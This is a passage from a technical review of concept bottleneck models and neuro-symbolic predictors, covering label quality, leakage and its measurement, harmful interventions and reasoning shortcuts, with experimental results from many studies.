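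The audit trained the same joint bottleneck model on both kinds of label. With species-wide labels, it predicted 94.8 percent of concepts and 72.6 percent of species correctly. With labels for individual photographs, the figures fell to 80.2 and 58.2 percent. The individual labels also contain errors, but training on them changes which parts of the image a model uses. In a model that scores each concept from small image patches, the strongest patch for a body concept was near the right body part in 46 percent of cases with individual labels and 18 percent with species-wide ones. The model trained on species-wide labels often predicted features of the belly or wing from the bird's head, which is a good clue to the species.

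A model that has memorised a list of attributes for each species should fail on a bird with an unusual combination of features. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CBM-Bench* with artificial bird images in which one attribute had been swapped for another. Six kinds of concept bottleneck model detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34 percent of cases, which is worse than chance. The researchers suggest that the models had memorised such lists.

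Like the bird data, the AwA2 dataset of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal assigns its 85 attributes to whole classes, according to *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). These attributes include "fierce" and "solitary", which a photograph can hardly show. The knee data have labels for individual X-rays, but radiologists did not assess most of the concepts for patients whose knees never reached grade 2, the standard threshold for arthritis on the original scale of 0 to 4. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in setting these concepts to zero, so some concept labels come from the grade they are supposed to help predict.

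### How good are labels from foundation models?

In a 2026 journal article, Debole and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones. They measured precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, and recall, the share of correct labels that the model assigns. On celebrity photographs, the best labeller was LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, CLIP had a precision of only 0.32 and a recall of 0.30. The researchers suspect that these pictures differ too much from the models' training data.

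On birds, Grounding DINO reached 0.97 and 0.90. Such close agreement with species-wide labels is surprising, because a labeller that marks only visible features should often disagree with them. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the detector recognises the features in each photograph.

In a follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few human labels can correct the automatic ones. Their model, VH-CBM, takes an image's representation from CLIP or from DINO, a network trained on images alone. For each concept, it fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts a new image's value from labelled images, giving more weight to similar ones. The similarity of two images at distance *d* is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2ρ²), where the scale ρ is fitted to the data. Similarity falls to 61 percent of its maximum at a distance of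 ρ and to about 1 percent at 3ρ. The method also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, so it can select the most uncertain concepts for people to label.

The next table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. In each cell, the first score is for the task and the second for the concepts. The tasks are to find a red pill-shaped object, predict a celebrity's recorded gender, recognise malignant skin lesions and identify bird species.

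| Model | Shapes | Faces | Skin | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, human labels for all images | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.77 | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.86 |
| Bottleneck, human labels for 340 images | 0.94 / 0.77 | 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.63 / 0.70 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 0.96 / 0.57 | 0.99 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.67 / 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
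| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 images | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.82 |

The label-free model predicted gender best, although many of its concept values were wrong. A user who saw only its task score would have no reason to doubt its explanations. On skin lesions, where the concepts are seven medical diagnoses, both models without human labels did poorly on the task and the concepts.

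With 340 labelled images, between 0.7 and 7 percent of the training data, VH-CBM had better concepts than either of them on all four datasets. Its success on birds calls for some caution. Part of it comes from the image network, since switching from CLIP to DINO raised the task score from 0.80 to 0.88. And because all birds of a species share the same labels, the method can do well by finding a labelled bird of the same species and copying its attributes.

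### Accuracy compared with unconstrained models in 2026

Alshami and colleagues compared bottleneck models with an unconstrained network of the same type, ResNet-50. *Hard* bottlenecks pass only zeros and ones to the head. The ordinary bottleneck and the CEM are *soft*, meaning they pass graded values or vectors.

| Dataset | Ordinary bottleneck (%) | CEM (%) | Hard bottlenecks (%) | Unconstrained (%) |
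|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 70 | 73 | 72–73 | 73 |
| Pascal-Part (objects) | 80 | 81 | 52–70 | 89 |
| PartImageNet (objects) | 71 | 75 | 9–10 | 77 |

On birds, the bottleneck now reduces task accuracy little or not at all. MCBM, a newer soft variant, even reached 74 percent on birds and 83 percent on Pascal-Part, but its concept accuracy was only 72 and 77 percent, compared with 95 percent or more for the others.

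PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true concept labels is about 12 percent accurate, so the hard models come close to the accuracy the concepts allow. The soft models' accuracy of 71 to 75 percent must depend on something other than which parts are present.

The gap also depends on the image network. On the 100 ImageNet classes, Tapli and colleagues measured 91.3 percent accuracy for an unconstrained linear classifier on ResNet-50 and 85.6 to 90.1 percent for bottlenecks, depending on which model scored the concepts. With Perception Encoder, a much stronger network, the unconstrained classifier reached 96.6 percent and the bottlenecks 93.6 to 96.1 percent. The gap was larger on Places365, a collection of 365 kinds of scene, where a ResNet-50 bottleneck reached 33.6 percent and the unconstrained classifier 47.3 percent. Training the bottleneck to imitate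 the unconstrained classifier raised its accuracy only to 35.4 percent.

### Choosing a small set of concepts

Adding concepts can often improve accuracy, but nobody can check thousands of them. Published label-free models have used up to ten thousand concepts for the CUB bird dataset. Debole and colleagues found that the models they tested were less accurate when restricted to the standard 112 concepts.

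Tapli and colleagues propose a way to judge a list of concepts before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest scores, convert the scores into shares that add up to 1, and compute the entropy of the shares. Entropy is low when a few concepts stand out. With four concepts, for example, equal shares have an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. With 100 concepts, the maximum is 4.61. On the ImageNet photographs, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for terms from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The difference was much smaller for birds, with 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The measure shows whether a model's scores single out some concepts for an image, but not whether those concepts are the right ones.

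Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, build the set one concept at a time:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder to extract a large pool of unnamed concepts from a frozen network.
2. Train an unconstrained classifier, the teacher, on the same network.
3. Find the images where the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's, and the regions that influence the teacher but not the bottleneck.
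4. From the concepts active in those regions, add the one that best accounts for the remaining difference. Repeat until the gap is small or stops shrinking.
5. Name the selected concepts.

Across six image collections, this method used 145 concepts on average, and its accuracy was 0.4 points below the teacher model's. Selecting concepts at random took 231 concepts, and accuracy was 2.1 points below the teacher's. The final model can also stop early on easy images. It needed two concepts to recognise a gorilla with 90 percent confidence, but 14 to recognise a polar bear with 95 percent confidence. Skin lesions required far more concepts than everyday objects. Stammer and colleagues warn that if the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the selection will reproduce it. They recommend that a person check the concept names, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

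*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of concepts with written descriptions. A vision-language model writes several descriptions of each image, usually five, and a program removes class names and related terms. A text classifier then predicts the class from the descriptions alone. The researchers find the concepts it uses by deleting phrases and measuring how far the score for the correct class falls. A person can intervene by editing the text. Cagliyan and colleagues call the design free of leakage because the classifier never receives the image. But the captions still have to be accurate. If the captioning model recognises a Savannah sparrow from behind and mentions its striped chest from general knowledge, the classifier will use a feature that the photograph does not show.

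## Can a bottleneck carry more than its concept names say?

A caption puts into words whatever it passes to the classifier. A concept value is a number, and it can contain information that its name doesn't suggest. Song sparrows have striped chests, as Savannah sparrows do. Suppose a model with the single concept "striped chest" outputs 0.90 for every Savannah sparrow and 0.99 for every song sparrow. A reader would take both values to mean "present", and a test of concept accuracy that rounds at 0.5 would count both as correct. Yet a head can use them to separate the species:

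score = 100 × striped chest − 95.

A positive score means song sparrow. Savannah sparrows get −5 and song sparrows get +4, so the model is always right. If a birdwatcher confirms that a Savannah sparrow has stripes by changing the stripe value from 0.90 to 1, the score rises to +5 and the model misidentifies the bird as a song sparrow.

This is *leakage*, information in a predicted concept value beyond what the concept's name covers. Here the extra information is about the species, but it can also be about another concept, for example if the value for stripes varies with the colour of the throat.

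### Good predictions from useless concepts

Joint training encourages leakage, because extra information in the concept values lowers the task loss. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can also occur in sequential training, where the concept predictor is fixed before the head starts to learn. They trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits through two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were absent from every image, so their true values were useless for the task. The head still reached 69 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This was possible because a predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the classifier's boundary, and this distance reflects the shape of the digit.

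Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unnamed neuron to hold information missing from the named concepts. In a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, the answer was "yes" if at least two were present. The true values of two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck with only those two reached 0.999, so its values must have contained information about the third. The extra neuron, meant for the third concept, did not solve the problem, because what it responded to varied from one training run to the next.

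Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained bottlenecks on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts. A head that received the true value of that concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they achieved with all ten. The single neuron worked as a general measure of severity, whichever concept it was named after.

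An early remedy was the hard bottleneck, which rounds both 0.90 and 0.99 to 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial tasks with deliberately irrelevant concepts. Graded values gave high accuracy, while rounded ones gave about 50 percent, as expected with irrelevant concepts. But rounding is not a complete solution, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together convey a lot about simple images such as digits. Rounding can also make a model useless when the concept list is short, as it did for the hard bottlenecks on PartImageNet.

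### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to see which parts of an image the bird models used to predict each concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and three methods failed to highlight the leg for "leg color", although the models had predicted both concepts correctly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps. For a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow, the model did not appear to rely on the bill to predict that the bill was shorter than the head. Such maps are weak evidence, given the problems with saliency methods, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods may be unsuited to bottleneck models.

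Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the same thing more directly by blacking out parts of the image. In bird photographs, hiding the body part that a concept refers to changed the predicted value by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for hiding an unrelated part. One model still predicted a tail's colour when the tail was covered, and the researchers conclude that it inferred the colour from the head or body. In photographs of everyday objects, where labels describe the individual picture, the two changes differed more, at 0.144 and 0.095 respectively.

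Species-wide labels encourage this behaviour because they train a model to predict features that may not be visible in the image. But Raman and colleagues also found it in artificial images where the shape at one position was independent of the shape at another. Their networks identified every shape correctly, yet engineered changes outside a shape's region could shift its concept value by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. The test did not limit the size of these changes, which could produce images unlike any the network would encounter in practice, so the result does not show how often ordinary images cause such errors. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the predictions more stable on ordinary images. Neither regularisation nor training on misleading examples solved the problem without reducing accuracy.

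Reading a concept from the wrong part of the image is different from leakage. If a model infers tail colour from a bird's head, the value may match the label exactly and carry no extra information, but it will still be wrong for a bird with an unusual tail.

### Why ordinary training creates no bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective itself. Their argument uses *mutual information*. I(*A*; *B*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *A* reduces the uncertainty about *B*, and I(*A*; *B* | *C*) measures the same for someone who already knows *C*. Let *X* be the input, *C*ⱼ a concept's true value and *Z*ⱼ the number that the model computes for it. Then

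I(*Z*ⱼ; *X*) = I(*Z*ⱼ; *C*ⱼ) + I(*Z*ⱼ; *X* | *C*ⱼ).

The first term on the right is information about the concept, and the second is all other information about the input. The concept loss pushes the first term up, but nothing in the usual training objective limits the second. In principle, *Z*ⱼ could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the concept loss. In the sparrow example, every bird has stripes, so the first term is 0. With equal numbers of the two species, the second term is 1 bit, exactly enough to identify the species.

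Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM), adds a penalty on the second term. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is proportional to the squared distance of *Z*ⱼ from a fixed target, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. With the usual S-shaped conversion to a probability, 0.90 corresponds to *Z*ⱼ = 2.2 and 0.99 to 4.6. A strong penalty would pull both values towards 3 (a probability of 0.95), and the difference between the species would disappear.

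To measure what remained, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties off the concept list. They then estimated the share of uncertainty about these properties that the model's representation removed, beyond what the concepts revealed. In each cell below, the first figure is this share and the second is task accuracy, both in percent.

| Model | Shapes3D (generated scenes) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | CUB (birds) |
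|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| CEM | 15.8 / 100.0 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 |
| MCBM, strong penalty | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

In the generated scenes, the penalty removed all the extra information, and accuracy collapsed because the task could not be solved without it. Almudévar and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the model has stopped relying on unnamed information. On photographs, the penalty removed much less. Almudévar and colleagues report that concept accuracy on birds stayed at about 96 percent, but Alshami and colleagues measured 72 percent for an MCBM in their own tests.

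### Measuring leakage

Left-out properties are known only in experiments. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore propose two scores that need only the concept and task labels. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the first, *concepts-task leakage* (CTL), as

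CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; *y*) − I(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

Here ĉ is the predicted concept value, *c* the true one, *y* the correct output and *H*(*y*) its entropy. In the sparrow example, the predicted value fully identifies the species while the true value gives no information about it, so CTL is 1, the maximum. The second score, *interconcept leakage* (ICL), measures how much more the predicted values of two concepts reveal about each other than the true values do.

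Parisini and colleagues found that these scores predict how well a model responds to interventions. They identify four main causes of leakage: an incomplete concept list, too little weight on the concept loss, concept representations with room for extra information, and an unsuitable head. An unsuitable head can cause leakage even when the concept list is complete. For example, a linear head cannot compute "either concept, but not both", so joint training may store the answer in the concept values.

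A low CTL score does not prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model's score is low because it predicts the label from the image, bypassing its concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two simpler tests. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels then carry no information about the images, so accuracy well above chance indicates leakage. The second replaces the predicted concept values with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the head was probably using information that the replacement removed, as in the sparrow example. This is not proof, because the head may also perform poorly on exact zeros and ones, which were rare in its training.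 Label-free bottlenecks leaked strongly in these tests.

### A leakage penalty for text and images

In March 2026, Moreau and colleagues added a leakage penalty to a bottleneck that takes text and images together as input. Their main task was to sort news articles into sport, music, food and technology, using each article's abstract and a photograph. A language model proposed 195 concepts, and other models supplied the labels. Early in training, the value for "athletic performance" differed between technology, music and food articles, although there is no obvious reason why it should.

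The penalty is the square of the CTL formula without the "max", so each predicted concept should carry exactly as much information about the category as the true concept. The researchers also replaced the linear head with one that learns a separate curve for each concept and category, much like an additive model. They call the result f-CBM. CT-CBM, a competing method, keeps only concepts that are easy to detect and relevant to the task.

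| Model | Accuracy (%) | CTL | Accuracy as true values replace predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 98.5 | – | – |
| Independent bottleneck | 97.3 | 0.027 | Rises, then slips slightly |
| Label-free bottleneck | 98.1 | 0.388 | Hardly changes |
| CT-CBM | 98.3 | 0.377 | Falls |
| f-CBM | 97.7 | 0.005 | Rises |

In a separate comparison, the penalty reduced task leakage by 73 percent and accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. It also reduced leakage between concepts, which it does not target directly. These results support a link between leakage and failed interventions, but the link is inconsistent. The label-free model and CT-CBM leaked about equally, yet only CT-CBM got clearly worse under intervention, and the independent model got slightly worse despite leaking little.

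The accuracy gap was much larger on a set of 15 bird species, where f-CBM reached 79.3 percent and an unconstrained model 91.3 percent. Even this result may overstate how well f-CBM performs, because the researchers generated the text for each bird from its own attribute labels.

### Wrong concept values without leakage

Removing leakage does not make a concept value correct. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, June 2026) separates leakage from incorrect concept values in post-hoc bottlenecks. It calls a concept layer faithful if its values match the true concepts on the task's own images. This definition is close to what the first section called naming, and narrower than faithfulness to everything the model computes.

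High task accuracy is weak evidence that a bottleneck's concept names describe the information it carries, as Tapli and colleagues showed with random strings. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, concept layers made of random directions also classified almost as well as meaningful layers of the same size.

The researchers then used generated images of single objects whose true shape, colour and texture they knew. They trained concept layers on different data and gave each layer two heads. One head learned from the predicted concept values, and the other applied the correct rule for mapping concepts to the 36 classes.

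| Training data for the concepts | Concept accuracy on task images (%) | Task accuracy, learned head (%) | Task accuracy, correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Task images, 25% of labels randomly wrong | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Visually different pictures, true labels | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

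None of the failures were visible when the learned head was used. In the third row, the concept layer had learned "striped" from pictures such as abstract patterns. It was 98 percent accurate on such pictures but much less accurate on the task images, even though "striped" meant the same in both. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute this error to the mismatch between the concept data and the task data.

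Developers can look for such a mismatch without any concept labels for the task. They train a classifier on the network's representations to tell the two sets of images apart. The more easily it succeeds, the larger the concept errors they should expect. Across four image datasets, the classifier's success had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual errors.

The results in the last two rows have a different cause, systematic mistakes in the labels. Random mistakes largely cancel out during training, but a labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects water teaches the model the wrong concept. Grounding DINO was trained on natural images and often missed the concepts in these artificial pictures. Its 85 percent concept accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because most concepts are absent from any one image.

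Leakage is a separate problem from inaccuracy. The values 0.90 and 0.99 both correctly indicate stripes, but the difference between them still leaks other information. A detector can also misidentify stripes without encoding anything else. If it does so because it learned from unsuitable pictures, it needs better concept data, and a leakage penalty would not fix it.

### The case for some leakage

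The remedies described so far treat leakage as a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that this view makes concept models impractical, because real concept lists are usually incomplete. When the list is incomplete, someone who knows every concept value can still learn more about the answer *Y* from the input *X* (formally, I(*Y*; *X* | *C*) > 0). Concept values without leakage cannot supply that extra information, so a designer who cannot complete the list has to accept either lower accuracy or some leakage.

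Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if each concept's representation divides into a part that an intervention changes and a residual part that it leaves alone, and if two conditions hold:

- **Sufficiency:** I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*), where *R* stands for all the residual parts. They contain the information about the answer that the concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** the part that an intervention changes adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would, given everything else in the representation.

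A sparrow model could meet these conditions by storing 1 for the stripes of both species and keeping the difference between them in a second number. Confirming the stripes would then do no harm.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds to the training objective the task loss that the model incurs when all its concepts are set to their true values. Under certain assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. Localisation is harder to enforce, but Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it follows anyway, because the simplest way for a network to reduce the loss is to read each concept from where the intervention puts it.

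The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A hybrid model with 500 additional unnamed neurons reached 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for an independent bottleneck. The hybrid detected the named concepts about as well as the independent bottleneck and improved when it received their true values. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights in the head for each species. The hybrid and the independent model shared 4.3 of them on average, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0.

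By these usual measures, the leaky model is no less interpretable than the pure one. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore thinks the general claim that leakage makes models uninterpretable can't be falsified until critics define interpretability. A pure model with an incomplete list of concepts explains only part of the problem, and it is less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when the list is incomplete, and accepts that spurious correlations are a legitimate worry, though one that applies to neural networks in general.

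The comparison of weights is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures because it covers only five of the hybrid's 522 inputs, and many small weights can together outweigh a few large ones. The gain of 26 percentage points depends on neurons that nobody can interpret, and a user who sees the 22 concepts cannot tell which predictions those neurons determined.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

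In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga and one of the researchers behind the CTL and ICL scores, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. Even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, correcting a concept can increase the expected error by any amount.

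Correcting a concept value can make a model's output worse. Suppose the right output for a Savannah sparrow is 1, and the model computes its output by adding its value for stripes to a residual number. For a badly lit sparrow, the stripes value is 0.1 and the residual is 0.9, so the output is 1. Correcting the stripes value to 1 without changing the residual gives 1.9, which raises the squared error from 0 to 0.81.

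The researchers then trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and simulated corrections in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss term, the full correction lowered it by 0.0019. But few users would check 50 concepts, and in 91.2 percent of the orders, the average loss rose above its starting value at some point. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for each correction that increases the loss, which reduced this share to 51.4 percent. Accuracy fell only from 78.2 to 78.1 percent.

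The share of harmful orders overstates the damage, since the largest increase along the way averaged only 0.0054 with the first loss and 0.0004 with both. These averages over many birds don't show how often a correction turned a right answer into a wrong one. Corrections did more harm when the concepts explained less of the task. Leakage may not be the only cause, because correcting one of two related concepts can give the head a combination that was absent from training.

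The two sides are now close on design. Almudévar and colleagues suggest, as future work, a separate variable for information that the task needs and the concepts lack, which is similar to the residual in Espinosa Zarlenga's proposal. They still disagree about what should count as evidence of interpretability. Defenders of leaky models rely on accuracy and on how much corrections help, and by those standards well-trained leaky models do better when concepts are missing. Critics want the displayed concepts to account for the prediction, which neither measure tests. The experiments also used recorded labels in place of human experts. A more decisive study would check whether people can predict a model's output from its displayed concepts, and whether a few corrections of their own improve that output.

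Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy and shows the doctor concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. A pure bottleneck without a concept for spread would ignore it. A leaky one might pick up traces of it and recommend the right treatment more often, but the doctor would see only the tumour grade and could not check the actual reason for the recommendation.

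## Can a model obey the right rules with the wrong concepts?

The bottleneck models in the last two sections learn their prediction head from data. In a *neuro-symbolic predictor*, an expert writes the head as a set of logical rules, and only the network that extracts concepts from the input learns from data. Developers usually train this network without concept labels, because labels are expensive. The concepts then get their names from the rules, and nothing else ties those names to what the network detects.

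Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a review of the problem, illustrate it with a self-driving car. The car has to stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise:

stop ⇔ pedestrian ∨ red light.

The sign ∨ means "or". Each training picture carries only the label "stop" or "go".

### From a picture to a rule

DeepProbLog is one of the best-known systems of this kind. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built it by adding neural networks to ProbLog, a programming language for reasoning with uncertain facts. Applied to the driving rule, it works as follows:

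1. Collect the rules that bear on the question "stop?" and the concepts they mention.
2. Run the network on the picture to get a probability for each concept.
3. Rewrite the rules as one logical formula, and compile it into a diagram that a computer can evaluate quickly.
4. Work through the diagram, multiplying probabilities at each "and" and adding them at each "or" between exclusive cases.

The result is the total probability of all concept combinations that lead to the output *y*:

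*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*), summed over the combinations *c* from which the rules derive *y*.

Suppose the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2 and "red light" 0.9:

| Combination | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | go |
| Pedestrian only | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | stop |
| Red light only | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | stop |
| Both | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | stop |

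The probability of "stop" is 0.92. In training, the system compares this number with the correct output, calculates how strongly each concept's probability affects the number, and passes these gradients back to the network. In this way, Manhaeve and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sums.

This approach is attractive for explanation because a user can trace every decision. If the car stops, the system can show which concept it detected and which rule applied. The rules are also binding, so the system never derives "go" from a detected red light.

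However, these gradients can reinforce the wrong concept. In the example, the gradient is 0.8 for "red light" and 0.1 for "pedestrian". If the picture shows a pedestrian and no red light, "stop" is still the correct output, but training pushes "red light" up eight times as strongly as "pedestrian".

### Counting reasoning shortcuts

A *reasoning shortcut* is a wrong assignment of meanings to concepts that still gives correct outputs under the rules. Unlike leakage, it needs no extra information in the concept values, which can be exact zeros and ones. The next table shows the intended assignment for the driving rule and two shortcuts:

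| Picture shows | Correct output | Intended | Swapped | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither | neither | neither |
| Pedestrian | stop | pedestrian | red light | red light |
| Red light | stop | red light | pedestrian | red light |
| Both | stop | both | both | red light |

There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to map the four true combinations to four predicted ones. To keep the output correct, "neither" has to map to "neither", since no other combination leads to "go". Each of the other three can map to any of the three that lead to "stop", which gives 1 × 3³ = 27 mappings. One is intended and 26 are shortcuts. All 27 give the correct output for every picture, so more training data of the same kind cannot distinguish the intended mapping from the shortcuts.

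Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved a general formula for this count. Let *g* be a true combination, α a mapping from true to predicted combinations, and β the function that applies the rules. The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings α that satisfy

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data,

minus one for the intended mapping.

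The count falls sharply if each predicted concept may depend only on its own true concept, so that a red light cannot influence the value for "pedestrian". Only 16 mappings have this form. To handle pictures with neither object correctly, a mapping must set each value to 0 when its object is absent. In pictures with only a pedestrian, "pedestrian" must then be 1, because nothing else can produce "stop". The same reasoning applies to "red light", which leaves only the intended mapping.

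This doesn't work for every rule. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, a network can swap 0 and 1 for both concepts and still give the right output every time.

Shortcuts also occur in trained models. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) gave DeepProbLog the correct rules for three tasks. When the model had to add two handwritten digits, its F1 score was 0.98 for the sums and 0.99 for the digits. When it only had to decide whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.99 for the output and 0.43 for the digits. On the third task, which used computer-generated scenes of a few objects, it scored 0.99 for the output and 0.25 for the concepts.

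### A false explanation, then a wrong action

If a car with the merged assignment is given a picture of a pedestrian crossing the road while the light is green, it correctly stops, but its explanation cites a red light that isn't there. A passenger could notice the error by comparing the explanation with the street, but a test of the car's decisions could not detect it.

The harm grows when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues imagine installing the same network in an ambulance, with a new rule that the ambulance may pass red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. The network classifies the person on the crossing as a red light and detects no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on, even though the new rule and the reasoning from it are correct.

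Formal verification has the same problem. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when the network's "pedestrian" variable is 1, but if that variable stays at 0 when people cross the road, the proof doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for them.

### Four causes

A developer can influence four things in the formula for the count: the rules, the training data, the training objective and the set of mappings the network can learn.

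With two yes-or-no concepts, the rule *y* = 2*c*₁ + *c*₂ gives each of the four combinations its own output, so correct outputs guarantee correct concepts. The driving rule, however, gives three combinations the same output.

**Data.** Suppose the car's network does keep "pedestrian" and "red light" as separate concepts, but every training picture with a pedestrian also shows a red light. The network can then ignore pedestrians and still stop correctly in those pictures, because the red light is enough reason to stop.

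**Objective.** Ordinary training rewards only correct outputs. An additional loss can penalise some shortcuts, for example those that merge two concepts.

A network that takes the whole image as input can learn mappings in which any object influences any concept. A more restricted architecture rules out some of these mappings in advance.

Marconato and colleagues review a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues that gives a simple test for rules applied to several similar objects, such as digits. It applies to a network that reads each object separately in the same way. If the rules give different outputs for any two different inputs that each repeat a single object, such as 3 and 3 compared with 4 and 4, then low output error guarantees low concept error. Addition passes the test because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ, but the odd-or-even task fails because both sums are even. The guarantee holds for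 training data that cover the task, and it weakens as the number of objects grows.

### Can one check a task before training?

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (April 2026) proved in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is *coNP-complete*. A single alternative mapping is enough to show that a task has a shortcut, and checking that mapping is quick. Showing that no alternative exists is harder, and no known method does it efficiently for every task. The proof turns any logical formula into a task that is free of shortcuts exactly when the formula has no solution, so the check is at least as hard as the classic problem of deciding whether a formula has no solution.

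Small tasks are still manageable. One of their examples has four images, one each of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last digits to add up to 3, the middle two to add up to 3, and all four to be different. Eight assignments of digits to images satisfy these rules. Labelling the image of 0 leaves two, and also labelling the image of 1 leaves only the correct one. In general, if *m* assignments of *r* concepts remain, a developer needs at least log*ᵣ*(*m*) labels, because each label has at most *r* possible values. Here log₄(8) = 1.5, so two labels are the minimum.

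Takemura and colleagues show that we can miss shortcuts if we only swap pairs of concepts and check whether the rules still hold. Suppose three images must show consecutive digits, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks the rule, but moving every digit up by one turns 0, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 0, which satisfies it.

Their program searches all assignments instead and can add constraints until only the intended one remains. By default, it considers only assignments that give each image a different concept. In a task with the digits 0 to 4 and the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, this restriction makes the solution unique. Without it, a network can also satisfy the sums by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. The program searches for such cases only if the user asks it to.

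### What the remedies cost

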